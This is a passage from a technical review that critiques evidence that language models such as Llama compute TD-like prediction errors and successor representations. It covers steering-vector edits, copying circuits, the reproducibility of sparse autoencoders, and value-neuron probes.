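Demircan and colleagues did not run this test, and neither a lesion nor scaling by −10 can replace it. Both change the latent by an amount that depends on its activity at that moment, so neither produces a prediction for a particular error.

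### An error signal that works only when edited

The closest experiment to switching off or rescaling the latent comes from research on grammar. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) set an error-like signal in Llama models to values they chose.

English can describe giving as "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her". A verb's bias is how strongly the model prefers the "to" form with that verb, on a scale from 0 to 1. People and language models tend to repeat the form of a sentence they have just read, which is called structural priming. Priming is stronger when the earlier sentence used a form that was unusual for its verb, and therefore more surprising, which suggests error-driven learning.

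Zhou and colleagues defined the error as e = b − s, where b is the verb's bias and s is 1 if the earlier sentence used the "to" form and 0 if it did not. For a verb with a bias of 0.9, the error is −0.1 after a "to" sentence and 0.9 after the other form. A positive error should make the model less likely to use the "to" form next.

The researchers gave the model sequences of sentences with the same verb and form, and recorded its activity at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged this activity over 10 sequences to get a steering vector, then added it to the model's activity while the model processed a new sentence presented alone. From layer 15 of Llama 2 13B onwards, the vectors reliably made the model favor the form of the sentences used to create them.

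To edit a vector, the researchers trained a regression to predict the bias or the error from it, then moved the vector just far enough to change the prediction to the value they wanted. Editing the bias worked well. Unedited vectors made the "to" form more likely when they came from verbs with a higher bias. Replacing each bias b with 1 − b reversed this relationship, and giving every verb the same extreme bias removed it.

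The vectors also contained the error signal. In the middle layers, the errors predicted for verbs left out of training had a rank correlation of up to 0.91 with the true errors. From layer 15 onwards, editing the error shifted the model's preference gradually and in the way error-driven learning predicts, but the same edits had no clear effect at layer 10.

The unedited steering vectors, however, did not produce error-driven behavior. If they had, sentences with a surprising form would have had the strongest effect, so a verb with a stronger bias toward the "to" form would have made that form less likely afterwards. It made the "to" form more likely instead. An earlier study by the same researchers had found the expected pattern when language models read the sentences in their prompt. The steering vectors contained an error signal that could influence the model, but adding them did not reproduce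 the error-driven learning.

Zhou and colleagues are cautious about this result. Much of the variation in their error comes from the form of the sentence, in the same way that much of the variation in a reward prediction error comes from the reward. They also recorded activity only at the verb, but the model may calculate or use the error at a later word.

The study implies that even if Llama responds correctly to an error inserted through a TD latent, it might not use the latent as an error signal in normal play. Researchers could check this in unedited runs by comparing steps where Llama received the same points and had the same expectation. If Llama uses the latent as an error signal, its later choices should shift more after the steps where the latent was more active.

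The effect of an edit may also depend on when in a conversation it is made. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to factual questions. Pushing the model's activity along this direction had the expected effect on questions about chakras when nothing else was in the prompt. After a long conversation in which the model had played a believer in chakras, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". In a conversation about consciousness, the effect stayed roughly the same throughout.

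The prompt for the two-step game also gets longer with every episode, and Demircan and colleagues lesioned the same latent throughout. An inserted error could have a different effect in episode 8, when Llama has just begun to make its own choices, than in episode 30, so researchers would need to repeat the test at several points in the game.

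## Do TD-like latents appear when there are no rewards?

Llama 3 70B also has latents that correlate with TD errors when it reads a list of words with no points in it. TD learning can work without rewards because it can learn which states tend to follow which in the same way it learns values. However, a model that only copies earlier transitions from its prompt could have very similar latents, and the published correlations do not show whether Llama is doing this or TD learning.

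### Predicting visits instead of points

Suppose a walk through a network of words earned 1 point for every visit to "horse". The value of each word would be the number of visits to "horse" expected when starting from that word, with later visits discounted. Repeating this calculation for every target word gives a table, M, with one row for each starting word and one column for each word visited. This table is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when starting from s, including the current visit if s and s′ are the same word.

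When the walk moves from s to s′, the TD error is

δ = 1(s) + γM(s′) − M(s)

Here M(s) is a whole row of the table, and 1(s) is a list with a 1 for the word s and a 0 for every other word, so the error is also a list with one number for each word. The list 1(s) replaces the reward, and there is no "max" because the learner doesn't choose where to go. The learner then adds αδ to the row M(s), as in Q-learning.

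Take the walk "cake, horse, gift, horse", with α = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a table that starts at 0:

| Move | Error for cake | Error for horse | Error for gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake to horse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| horse to gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gift to horse | 0 | 0.0495 | 1 |

The third move has a small error for "horse" because the "horse" row already has an entry of 0.05 for "horse". The update gives the "gift" row an entry of about 0.0025 for "horse", so the table now records that "horse" tends to come soon after "gift".

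### What Llama did with the word lists

Demircan and colleagues used a network of 15 words in three communities of five. Each word has four neighbors, mostly in its own community, and each community has two bottleneck words that link it to the others. Each of the 20 random walks used newly chosen words. Llama's accuracy averaged 24.3% and reached the 25% ceiling after about 100 transitions.

Llama needs only information about each word's neighbors to do this, so the researchers looked for signs that it also represents the layout of the whole network. They drew two-dimensional maps in which words with similar vectors lie close together. The maps from later blocks looked more like a map of the successor representation than those from earlier blocks did.

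They also trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector whether it was a bottleneck. They tested it on held-out walks, so it could not rely on particular words. This worked from about block 20 onwards and best around the middle of the model. The signal may be weak, because nine of the 15 words are not bottlenecks, so always answering "no" would be right 60% of the time, and the accuracy axes on the plots for Gemma and Qwen only go up to 70%.

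The main comparison was between two learners. One learns M from TD errors. The other counts transitions and keeps a table T, in which T(s, s′) is the share of moves from s that went to s′. Its error is surprise, which is −log T(s, s′) for the word that came next and −log(1 − T(s, s′)) for every other word. These are the highest correlations with Llama's latents:

| | TD learner | Counting learner |
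|---|---|---|
| What it has learned | 0.62 (successor representation) | 0.49 (transition table) |
| Its error | 0.60 (TD error) | 0.18 (surprise) |

Centered kernel alignment, a second method that doesn't use SAEs, gave the same ranking. It compares all of Llama's vectors with a learner's lists at once and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The results for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B also matched. Demircan and colleagues concluded that Llama learns the structure of the network through TD learning.

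### A latent for a single word

The formulas show several problems with this conclusion that Demircan and colleagues do not discuss. First, δ contains the identity of a word. While M is near 0, δ is almost exactly 1(s), so the error for "horse" is 1 when the walk leaves "horse" and about 0 otherwise. A latent that only marked that word would match this error almost perfectly.

The match gets worse as M grows, but M doesn't grow much in 400 transitions. With γ = 0.99, each row of a fully learned table adds up to 100. Each word comes up about 27 times in a walk, and with α = 0.05 its row reaches a total of only about 1.3. Roughly 0.8 of this is for the word itself and 0.13 for each of its four neighbors. By a rough calculation, a latent that marked the word the walk had just left would have a correlation of about 0.7 with that word's TD error over the whole walk, which is higher than the 0.60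 the researchers found.

Llama must carry some signal of the current word to predict the next one. The SAEs have too few varying latents to give each word in the 20 walks its own. But the researchers picked the best latent for each word separately in each walk, so a latent for animals could serve as a latent for "horse" in a walk with no other animals.

These figures are for errors at single steps, whereas Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the whole history. They do not explain how they did this for an error with 15 parts. If they averaged over every transition so far, the average would depend largely on how often each word had appeared, and would change slowly enough to raise the problem of drift.

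The comparison between M and T has a similar flaw. M counts the current visit, so the entry for "horse" is highest at "horse" itself. In T, the same entry is 0, because a word never follows itself. By the end of a walk, a latent that activates on "horse" would correlate at about 0.96 with the "horse" column of M and at −0.16 with the same column of an accurate T. The successor representation could therefore correlate better with the latents than T does just because Llama represents the current word. Removing the current visit from M, or adding it to T, would make the comparison fairer.

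Surprise is at a disadvantage because it is a logarithm and the correlation coefficient measures only linear relationships. A transition that the counting learner has never seen has a probability of 0 and therefore infinite surprise, so the calculation needs a minimum probability, which the paper does not report. With a minimum of one in a million, the surprise on first seeing a transition is 13.8, while a familiar transition with a probability of 0.25 has a surprise of 1.39. A latent that was equally active on every arrival at "horse" would have a correlation of about 0.95 with surprise from an accurate table. Over a whole walk with four first-time arrivals, the correlation would fall to about 0.57.

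Since 0.57 is still far above 0.18, the logarithm is probably not the only cause, and timing could be another. At the comma after "horse", Llama cannot predict the next word with certainty. If the researchers paired its activity there with the move from "horse" to the next word, surprise would depend mostly on a random event that had not happened yet. The TD error would be affected less, because 1(s) would mark "horse", which Llama has just processed. Demircan and colleagues don't say which move they paired with each vector.

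Even a fair win for the successor representation would not show that Llama had learned it from TD errors. A counting learner can calculate the same table from T:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Here I is the table that counts only the current visit, γT adds the visits expected one step later, and so on. Changing the network halfway through the walk could help distinguish the two methods. A counting learner could immediately revise its predictions for every word that leads to the changed link, while a TD learner would first have to pass through those words again.

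### Copying and mixing

Demircan and colleagues ask whether induction heads could produce these representations. An induction head is an attention head that attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token. It works with previous-token heads, which copy information about each token into the next position. If "horse" followed "cake" earlier in the prompt, this circuit makes the model more likely to predict "horse" when "cake" appears again.

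Transformers can learn such circuits from data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random sequences of ten states. When the training data came from enough different random processes, the first layer learned to attend to the previous state. The second layer then found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged over the states that followed them. This gives the counted table T without any TD error.

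Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) started the debate about word networks with *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid, gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over the grid, and averaged the model's vectors for each word. With enough text, a two-dimensional plot of these averages looked like the grid. The averages for neighboring words moved closer together shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, so Park and colleagues argued that this reorganization lets the model do the task.

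They rejected copying as an alternative explanation because Llama improved more slowly than a program that copies perfectly. In a network of 25 words, their formula gives such a program 87% accuracy after 50 words. But slow improvement does not rule out copying, because a model may copy imperfectly or need several examples first. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, uses similar reference points only to mark when copying becomes possible.

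Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested the copying explanation in the same model by switching off attention heads. Accuracy was the total probability the model gave to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
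| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Switching off the induction heads left the grid visible in the plots, while switching off the previous-token heads disrupted it. Arditi attributes this to previous-token heads mixing each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbor. Averaged over many visits, a word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and all its neighbors. To check this, Arditi added to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbors' vectors, and this single step made the grid appear.

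The same step would produce communities in the network that Demircan and colleagues used. Suppose the 15 words start with unrelated vectors of equal length. After one round of mixing, two words that are not bottlenecks have a cosine similarity of 0.55 if they belong to the same community and still 0 if they don't. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

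Mixing also gives a reason to expect a match with the successor representation, M. Adding the average of a word's neighbors to the word itself applies I + T, which matches the first two terms of the series for M when γ is close to 1. More rounds of mixing in later blocks would bring in more distant words. Llama could therefore have latents that resemble M more closely than they resemble T alone, without calculating a TD error.

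### Replies to the copying account

Arditi acknowledges that the simple mixing step leaves out how real attention heads transform the information they copy. It is also unclear why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the beginning of the text. Arditi suggests that *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), which describes a similar mixing process across the text and the layers, may give a fuller explanation.

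The experiments also differ from those of Demircan and colleagues, who used a larger model and put commas between the words. Because the token before each word is then a comma, a previous-token head could pass on the previous word only if an earlier layer had already copied that word to the comma. Switching off these heads in Llama 3 70B would show whether the TD latents depend on them.

Another reply is that the grid may be part of how copying works. Park and colleagues moved the vector for the current word to another word's place in the two-dimensional plot. Llama's top prediction was then a neighbor of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They concluded that these two dimensions have some effect on predictions but do not fully explain them.

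In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed three dimensions that held most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid dimensions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how the copying heads help. However, the dimensions that separate words on the plot also help identify the current word, and losing that information would harm copying too.

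*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that copying and learning the overall structure happen together. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring of the same 16 words. When each made up half of the text, the grid appeared in one pair of dimensions and the ring in another pair at right angles to it. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But their method, principal component analysis, always gives dimensions at right angles, so the right angle is not evidence of two separate representations. Their measure of distance between neighbors should have fallen as the model learned the ring, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

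Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the vector at the last word of a grid walk and inserted it into a ring walk that ended with the same word. Inserting it after block 30 of 32 transferred 98.7% of the preference for grid neighbors. The preference extended to neighbors that had never appeared next to the word in the ring walk, which they take as evidence that copying alone doesn't explain the result. But the grid walk was 1,400 tokens long, so it almost certainly included those pairs. By block 30, the inserted vector could contain next words that the model had already copied from the grid walk.

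In their other experiment, they averaged the difference between grid and ring vectors over 1,000 walks of each kind. They added this average to the model's activity in new ring walks, instead of inserting a complete vector from one walk. This moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect. The average difference had much less effect on particular links that were missing from the ring walk. This is consistent with a general signal for the type of network, with the details still coming from copying.

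### Do models use the structure they represent?

A model can represent a network without being able to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families read walks over grids and lines of words. The models reliably continued a walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their own answer, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, although their vectors reflected the network about equally well in both cases. The main difference was that a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction when it was in the user's message.

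A second task required the models to use the layout. After a walk, the prompt gave example word pairs for a rule such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid and lower in most other cases. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty learning the rule does not fully explain the failures. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but they play no causal role in the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, did better on lines but failed on grids.

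In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with the same kind of network but the words in different places. The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, although probes could recover the network from the models' vectors equally well with or without them.

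Matsutani and colleagues then removed the dimensions that encoded the network in three Qwen3 models. This hurt performance more than removing random dimensions did, and the gap was larger when the prompt included solved examples. The models therefore seemed to rely more on the representation when given examples, though the researchers say the improvement came partly from shortcuts such as ruling out candidate answers.

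In Demircan and colleagues' task, Llama needs to know only each word's neighbors in the graph to predict the next word, so its lower accuracy after the block 64 lesion does not show that it uses the successor representation, M. A better test would be to ask Llama which words are likely to appear within the next few steps, then check whether changing the latents that match M changes those answers but not its next-word predictions.

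## How far can the sparse autoencoders themselves be trusted?

An SAE always produces latents, whether or not the language model uses them. Demircan and colleagues used SAEs both to find the TD latents and to lesion them, so a flaw in the SAEs would affect both kinds of evidence. Since 2025, several groups have tested how much latents depend on the model and how much on the SAE's settings. Their results are a good reason to check any TD latent that has appeared in only one SAE.

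### Training the same autoencoder twice

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had about 32,000 latents and learned from the same activity in Pythia 160M, a small language model. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to get the highest average cosine similarity across pairs. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

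Only 42% of the latents were shared between the SAEs, and only 30% were shared between larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A latent can therefore be interpretable and still be missing from another SAE.

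The design of the Llama study's SAEs is reassuring because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds overlap more when they use the standard ReLU and sparsity penalty, and when they are smaller. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds.

The results on the amount of training data are less reassuring. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different numbers of vectors from Gemma 2 2B with an SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that matched by the same strict standard. BatchTopK is a newer design that keeps only the largest activities in each batch.

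| Training vectors | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million vectors already reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have stabilized. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever researchers study individual latents.

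Each two-step SAE had 16,384 latents but was trained on only 18,000 vectors, about 1/280 of the smallest number in the table. It had about 268 million weights, while the training vectors contained only 147 million numbers in total. Training took only about 2,100 steps.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a game with four paths varies much less than ordinary text. If 30 latents vary, there are 600 training vectors for each. But many of those vectors are near-copies, since they come from only 300 runs of the same game. Demircan and colleagues report results from one SAE per block for each task, so we don't know whether a second SAE trained on block 34 would have the same TD latent.

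Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many seeds, models and SAE designs, the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. They also tended to lie in the same small subspaces across seeds, so different SAEs often represented the same subspace with different directions.

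This could change the result of a search for TD errors. Suppose one SAE has two latents with equal variance, one that follows the error perfectly and one that follows something unrelated. A second SAE might describe the same plane with both directions rotated by 45 degrees. If we ignore the ReLU, the best correlation between a single latent and the error would fall from 1 to 0.71, even though the two SAEs would contain the same information.

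### Larger autoencoders split and combine features

Researchers also have to choose the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Inserting some latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Inserting others made reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured.

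Some of the duplicates were finer versions of one latent in the smaller SAE, while others combined several of its latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate the second case with colored shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colors and three for shapes, and use one of each to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with one, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

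An SAE could combine reward and expectation in the same way. Suppose a player expects either 1 or 5 points and receives either 0 or 6, with all four combinations equally common:

| Expected | Received | Prediction error | Latent for reward | Latent for one combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The reward latent has a correlation of 0.83 with the prediction error, compared with 0.80 for the combination latent. The combination latent looks more like an error signal because it depends on both reward and expectation. But Llama might store reward and expectation separately and never subtract one from the other, in which case the combination would exist only in the SAE.

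Leask and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is sensible for many purposes, but in a search for TD errors, choosing the size with the highest correlation would make a chance match more likely.

### Untrained models and random directions

SAEs trained on a model with random weights show what the method can find without any learned computation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on normal and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used the description to judge which words would activate the latent.

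In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. This is probably because a word enters the model as the same vector every time, and random blocks preserve much of that pattern. Giving each occurrence of a word a new random vector lowered the scores to near chance.

The latents did differ in the range of words they responded to, which widened in later layers of trained models but stayed at one word or a few in random models. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

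Every vector in the two-step data comes from the word "pick", so a TD latent cannot simply be a detector for one word, and its changes must reflect the earlier text. But attention with random weights also brings in earlier text, mixing the tokens in roughly equal amounts. The game's instructions take up about 40 tokens and each episode about 25, so the instructions would make up about 60% of the mixture after one episode, 14% after ten and 5% after thirty. An SAE could turn this declining share into a latent that correlates with TD errors, which also shrink during a run.

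Another test keeps the trained language model but makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways. They fixed the decoder directions at random values, fixed the encoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. They compared these SAEs with normal ones, mainly on Gemma 2 2B:

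| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that the usual tests can't confirm that an SAE has found the model's own features, though the normal SAEs may still have learned something useful. Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that reconstruction improved early in training while many directions stayed close to their random starting points. The SAEs in the Llama study may be particularly prone to this because they were trained so briefly.

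The best of many random directions could match the highest correlation found in the two-step game. Suppose that in every block, Llama's activity at "pick" varied equally in 30 independent directions, and that some mixture of them gave the TD error exactly. Among 2,400 random directions, 30 in each of the 80 blocks, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.58 with the error, the same as the latent in block 34. The search included about as many varying latents. Real activity varies more in some directions than in others, so the exact agreement is a coincidence. Still, Llama's activity could contain a TD error even if the latent isolated it no better than the best of many random directions.

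### Why a prediction error is hard for an autoencoder

The sparsity penalty favors features that are usually off. An ordinary prediction error fits this fairly well in a stable game, because it is close to zero once the player knows what to expect. The averaged errors in the Llama study fit less well. On the grid, the average over the whole history is below zero for most of the record, so a latent that tracks it has to be active, and add to the penalty, most of the time.

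SAEs can also miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. The SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%. In the two-step game, the informative first steps after a change of rules make up about 1% of the training vectors, so an SAE could reconstruct them poorly and still reconstruct the rest well.

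A TD error is also graded, and an SAE may split a graded quantity across several latents. The first version of *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves that this must happen when activity lies on a smooth surface and the SAE can use no more latents than the surface has dimensions. Points close together on the surface then activate different sets of latents.

For example, suppose the error takes each whole value from 0 to 6 equally often. A latent that is off until the error passes 4 and then rises with it has a correlation of 0.78 with the error. A latent that is active only from 2 to 4, with its peak at 3, has a correlation of 0. Both help describe the error, but a search for high correlations would find only the first.

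A reward prediction error also depends on history, but a standard SAE learns from each token separately. Its loss is a sum over tokens, so the order of the training vectors doesn't affect it. Lubana and colleagues (2026) argue that this amounts to assuming that latents are independent across tokens and that the number of latents needed stays about the same throughout a text.

Neither assumption fits the two models tested, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors for the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current vector, and the activity became more complex as the text went on. In the two-step game, the record also gets longer with every episode, but the SAE applies the same penalty throughout. A standard latent can still follow history, because the vector at "pick" may already contain Llama's summary of earlier episodes. But SAE training doesn't favor latents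 that change over time in a sensible way.

### Separating what is new from what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues propose a different kind of SAE that splits each vector x into two parts:

x = predictable part + new part

The method splits each token's vector into a predictable part, which an attention layer learns to build from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a new part, which is whatever remains. Only the new part has to be sparse. In Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part followed slow changes, such as the events in a story, while the new part followed details that changed from word to word.

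The new part resembles a prediction error, since both subtract a prediction from what actually happened. But it is the unpredicted part of the model's whole activity, not of the reward. Suppose the game showed a mango instead of an orange, and the player knew that both led to 6 points. The word would be new, but the TD error would not change. Like a surprise signal, the new part also has no built-in sign for better or worse.

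The timing is different too. If Llama computes a TD error when it reads the number of points, the error may be part of what is new at that token. By the next "pick", that token is part of the context, so an error signal copied forward from it could end up in the predictable part. Researchers would therefore need to search both the new and the predictable parts for TD latents.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) use the order of tokens differently in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features and add a loss term that encourages these latents to have similar activity at neighboring tokens. The term also discourages similar activity in unrelated texts, so the latents can't just stay constant. In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the high-level latents grouped text by topic much more clearly than the latents of standard sparse autoencoders did, while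 the remaining latents mostly followed grammar.

This could help find slowly changing quantities, such as the value of a path the player takes repeatedly. It is less suitable for TD errors, which can jump from one step to the next. If researchers applied the extra term to successive "pick" vectors, it would discourage high-level latents from responding differently to fruit and points. It might also favor a latent that merely drifts with the prompt's length.

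### Would a plain probe do better?

Researchers who already know what quantity they are looking for don't need an SAE, because they can train a probe to predict it directly from the model's activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that use SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

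For each task, researchers chose the best method on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another. Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five standard methods slightly reduced the average score, and they chose an SAE probe for only 14 tasks. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common. When many labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than a standard one.

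One defense of SAEs is that they are the wrong tool for finding TD errors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Peng, Movva and colleagues' paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The TD error is a known concept with an exact formula, so by this standard a probe is the more natural way to test whether Llama's activity contains it.

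But a probe can also mislead, because it can compute the error itself. Suppose Llama stores the reward along one direction and the expected reward along another. A linear probe can give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and predict the error perfectly even if Llama never does the subtraction. An SAE isn't trained to predict the error, so a single latent that tracks it is somewhat better evidence that Llama combines the two, provided the sparsity penalty didn't create the combination. Researchers would learn more from using both methods than from using either one alone.

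### Checks for a TD latent

Researchers could feasibly repeat the training for block 34 with ten seeds at each of three sizes. This would take 30 SAEs, fewer than the 80 that Demircan and colleagues trained for the two-step game. For each SAE, researchers could use half of the runs to choose the best TD latent, then compare its activity with the original latent's in the other half. Similar activity matters more than similar directions, since several directions may describe the same region. They should also repeat the lesion with each SAE's latent.

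For a baseline, researchers could randomize Llama's weights, give it the same records of the game, and repeat the whole search. The trained model's best latent should match the TD errors clearly better than the random model's. The difference should be largest just after a rule change, when the error jumps but an equally weighted average of all earlier tokens shifts only slightly. Repeating the search on the trained model with random decoder directions would show how much the SAE's learned directions add.

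A linear probe on the vectors from block 34 would help explain the correlation of 0.58. The researchers would have to test it on complete runs held out from training, since a probe with 8,192 inputs can easily fit chance patterns in a few thousand examples. A probe correlation of 0.9 would mean that the block contains much more information about the error than the latent captures, while a correlation of about 0.6 would mean that the latent already captures most of what a linear method can read there.

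Finally, the latent should also predict TD errors in a game that was not in the SAE's training data. The new game could have different objects, more choices and random rewards, but it should keep the words "You pick" so that the vectors still come from the same token. Researchers would keep both the SAE and the chosen latent fixed. Some loss of accuracy would be normal. When Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test examples in eight tasks, for instance by translating them into another language, SAE probes often performed worse than ordinary ones. Researchers should therefore also test the probe from the original game on the new one. If the probe still predicted TD errors but the latent did not, the problem would probably be the SAE. If both failed, Llama might represent the error differently in each game, or the original match might have depended on details of the first game.

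## Do other methods also find values and prediction errors?

Other methods find value-like signals in language models fairly reliably, but their evidence for prediction errors is weaker. The two most informative studies are from 2026. One trained probes on models solving math problems, and the other looked for a single direction in a model's activity that shows whether its current approach is working. Neither used an SAE, so the doubts about SAEs don't apply to them, but they have other problems.

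### Predicting a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou treat a written solution as a series of states. Each state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The only reward, r, comes at the end, and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a state s is the average reward over all the ways the model might continue:

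V(s) = E[r | s]

If a model reached the right answer in 70 of 100 continuations of a half-written solution, the value of that state would be about 0.7. The value depends on the model as well as the text, since a model that is better at math might finish the same solution correctly more often.

The researchers trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict this value from the residual stream after a given layer. They trained it to minimize the sum of squared TD errors. At each token before the end, the error is γ times the next prediction, minus the current prediction. At the end, it is r minus the last prediction. Because the TD learning happens in the probe, a good fit does not show that the language model does TD learning.

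The loss can also favor a probe that reacts too slowly. Suppose half of a model's attempts succeed, and one step in the middle decides whether each attempt succeeds. The true value goes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 at that step, so a probe that tracked it exactly would have one error of 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. A probe that moved only to 0.75 or 0.25, and went the rest of the way when the reward arrived, would have two errors of 0.25, and their squares would add up to 0.125. Standard TD learning avoids this by treating the later prediction as fixed during each update.

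The main test used the probe's prediction at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The score was the AUC, which is the chance that a question the model later answers correctly gets a higher prediction than one it gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Xu and colleagues then pruned the probe. For each coordinate of the residual stream, they added up the sizes of its weights in the probe's first layer, and they removed the coordinates with the smallest totals. The AUC stayed roughly level even after they removed 99% of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, these are about 36 of the residual stream's 3,584 coordinates. Pruning gave similar results in Llama and Phi models, and on coding and instruction-following tasks.

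This shows that a few coordinates are enough for the prediction, but the other coordinates could contain the same information. A few coordinates may also have dominated the probe from the start because their activity was much larger than that of the others. Removing the others would then change little, regardless of where information about value is stored in the model.

The next table compares ways of predicting success before the answer begins, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

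| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.60 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first answer token | 0.48 |

The value neurons did best on average, but question length came close, and for the smallest model question length did better on both sets of questions. The probes read layers 2 to 4, where the model has barely started processing the question, so they may mostly detect how hard a question looks. The value neurons also had a small advantage because their AUC was taken from the best pruning level.

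At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of math problems. By then the model's activity can reflect the whole solution, including any signs of a mistake.

### Removing the value neurons

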